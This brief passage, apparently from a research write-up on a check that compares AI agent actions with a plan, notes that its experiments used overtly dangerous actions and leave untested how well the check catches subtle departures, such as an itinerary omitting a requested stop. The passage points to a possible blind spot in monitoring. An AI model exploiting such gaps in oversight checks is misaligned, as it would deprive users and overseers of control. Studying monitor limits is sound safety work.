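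These experiments used actions that were dangerous in themselves. They don't show how often the check would detect a harmless-looking departure from a plan, such as an itinerary that leaves out a place the user asked to visit.
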